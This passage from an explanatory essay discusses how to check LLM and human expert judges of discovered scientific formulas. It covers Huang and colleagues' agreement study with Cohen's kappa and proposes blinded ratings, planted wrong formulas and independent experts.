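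These scores depend on a judge that nobody compared with human experts. OpenAI makes both the judge and GPT-6-Astra, so repeating the scoring with another company's judge would be useful.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, compared their judges with people. They collected 118 problems from current research and wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each, based on the scientific literature. For example, a formula might have to stay positive or always increase with a certain variable. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked these requirements by reading the formula's code and running it on test inputs.

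Five experts judged a sample of 135 items, and Huang and colleagues compared the model's answers with the majority opinion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of items on which two judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each approve 80% of formulas. They would agree by chance 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree 94% of the time, kappa is (0.94 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.81.

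Kappa between the language model and the experts was 0.82, within the range for pairs of experts. This is good evidence that the model can replace an expert in answering specific questions of this kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the lists contain every important requirement. It also doesn't show that the answers are correct, because experts who agree can all be wrong.

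It was worth asking these questions separately because a formula's accuracy was a poor guide to the answers. When two language models proposed formulas of different accuracy for the same problem, the more accurate formula met more of the requirements only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

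GPT-5.4-mini did less well when it had to choose the best of five formulas. In 60% of cases, another of the five was at least as good as the one it chose on both accuracy and scientific requirements, and better on one of them. The tasks weren't equivalent, because here the model didn't have the list of requirements or the test data. But an expert who gives only an overall opinion may be at a similar disadvantage.

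### A better way to collect expert ratings

In a better procedure, before seeing any formula, each expert would write down which variables they expect to matter, which way the output should move with each one, and what should happen at extreme inputs. They would also estimate the output for a few cases, some of them unusual. The third apartment experiment gives some support for this step, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say it still needs testing. Written predictions also make it harder for an expert to invent a reason for a surprising term after seeing it.

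The experts would then read the formulas without seeing R², the simplicity score or the name of the program. They would answer specific questions and look for inputs that make each formula fail before giving an overall rating. They could then see the scores and plots and revise their ratings. The organisers would keep both sets of ratings to see how much the extra information changed them. A separate group would see the scores and plots without the formula, to show what reading the formula added.

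Some of the formulas should be wrong on purpose. Organisers can make these by removing a term, reversing a sign or replacing a variable with a proxy, then refitting the constants. The planted formulas should have about the same size and accuracy as the others, so that experts can't identify them by their appearance or scores.

An expert may also approve a familiar formula from memory. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem with language models, so for one test they generated data from published formulas with new terms added. For the best-known formulas, the models recovered at least the published part 92% of the time but the complete new formula only about 12% of the time. Organisers could test human experts the same way, by including a textbook formula that is wrong for the data because it lacks the added term.

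A few planted wrong formulas aren't enough to measure an expert's error rate precisely. An expert who approves 26% of wrong formulas still has about a 5% chance of rejecting ten in a row. To rule out an error rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, the expert would have to reject roughly 30 in a row. Experts who know that some formulas are wrong may be more suspicious than usual, so they might approve more wrong formulas in ordinary work than in the test.

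Several experts should rate the formulas separately before discussing them. Suppose three experts, like the expert at the start, each approve 90% of correct formulas and 40% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three would approve 73% of correct formulas and 6% of wrong ones. Their unanimous approval would raise the probability that a formula is correct from 20% to 74%, compared with 36% for one expert's approval.

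If the three experts always make the same mistakes, their unanimous approval is worth no more than one expert's. Experts trained in the same theory may all accept the same wrong term, as many doctors did with the explanation of the kidney coefficient, so it helps to include people with different backgrounds, such as a statistician who knows how the data were collected. The planted formulas can show whether the experts' mistakes overlap, but only for the kinds of error the organisers thought to include.
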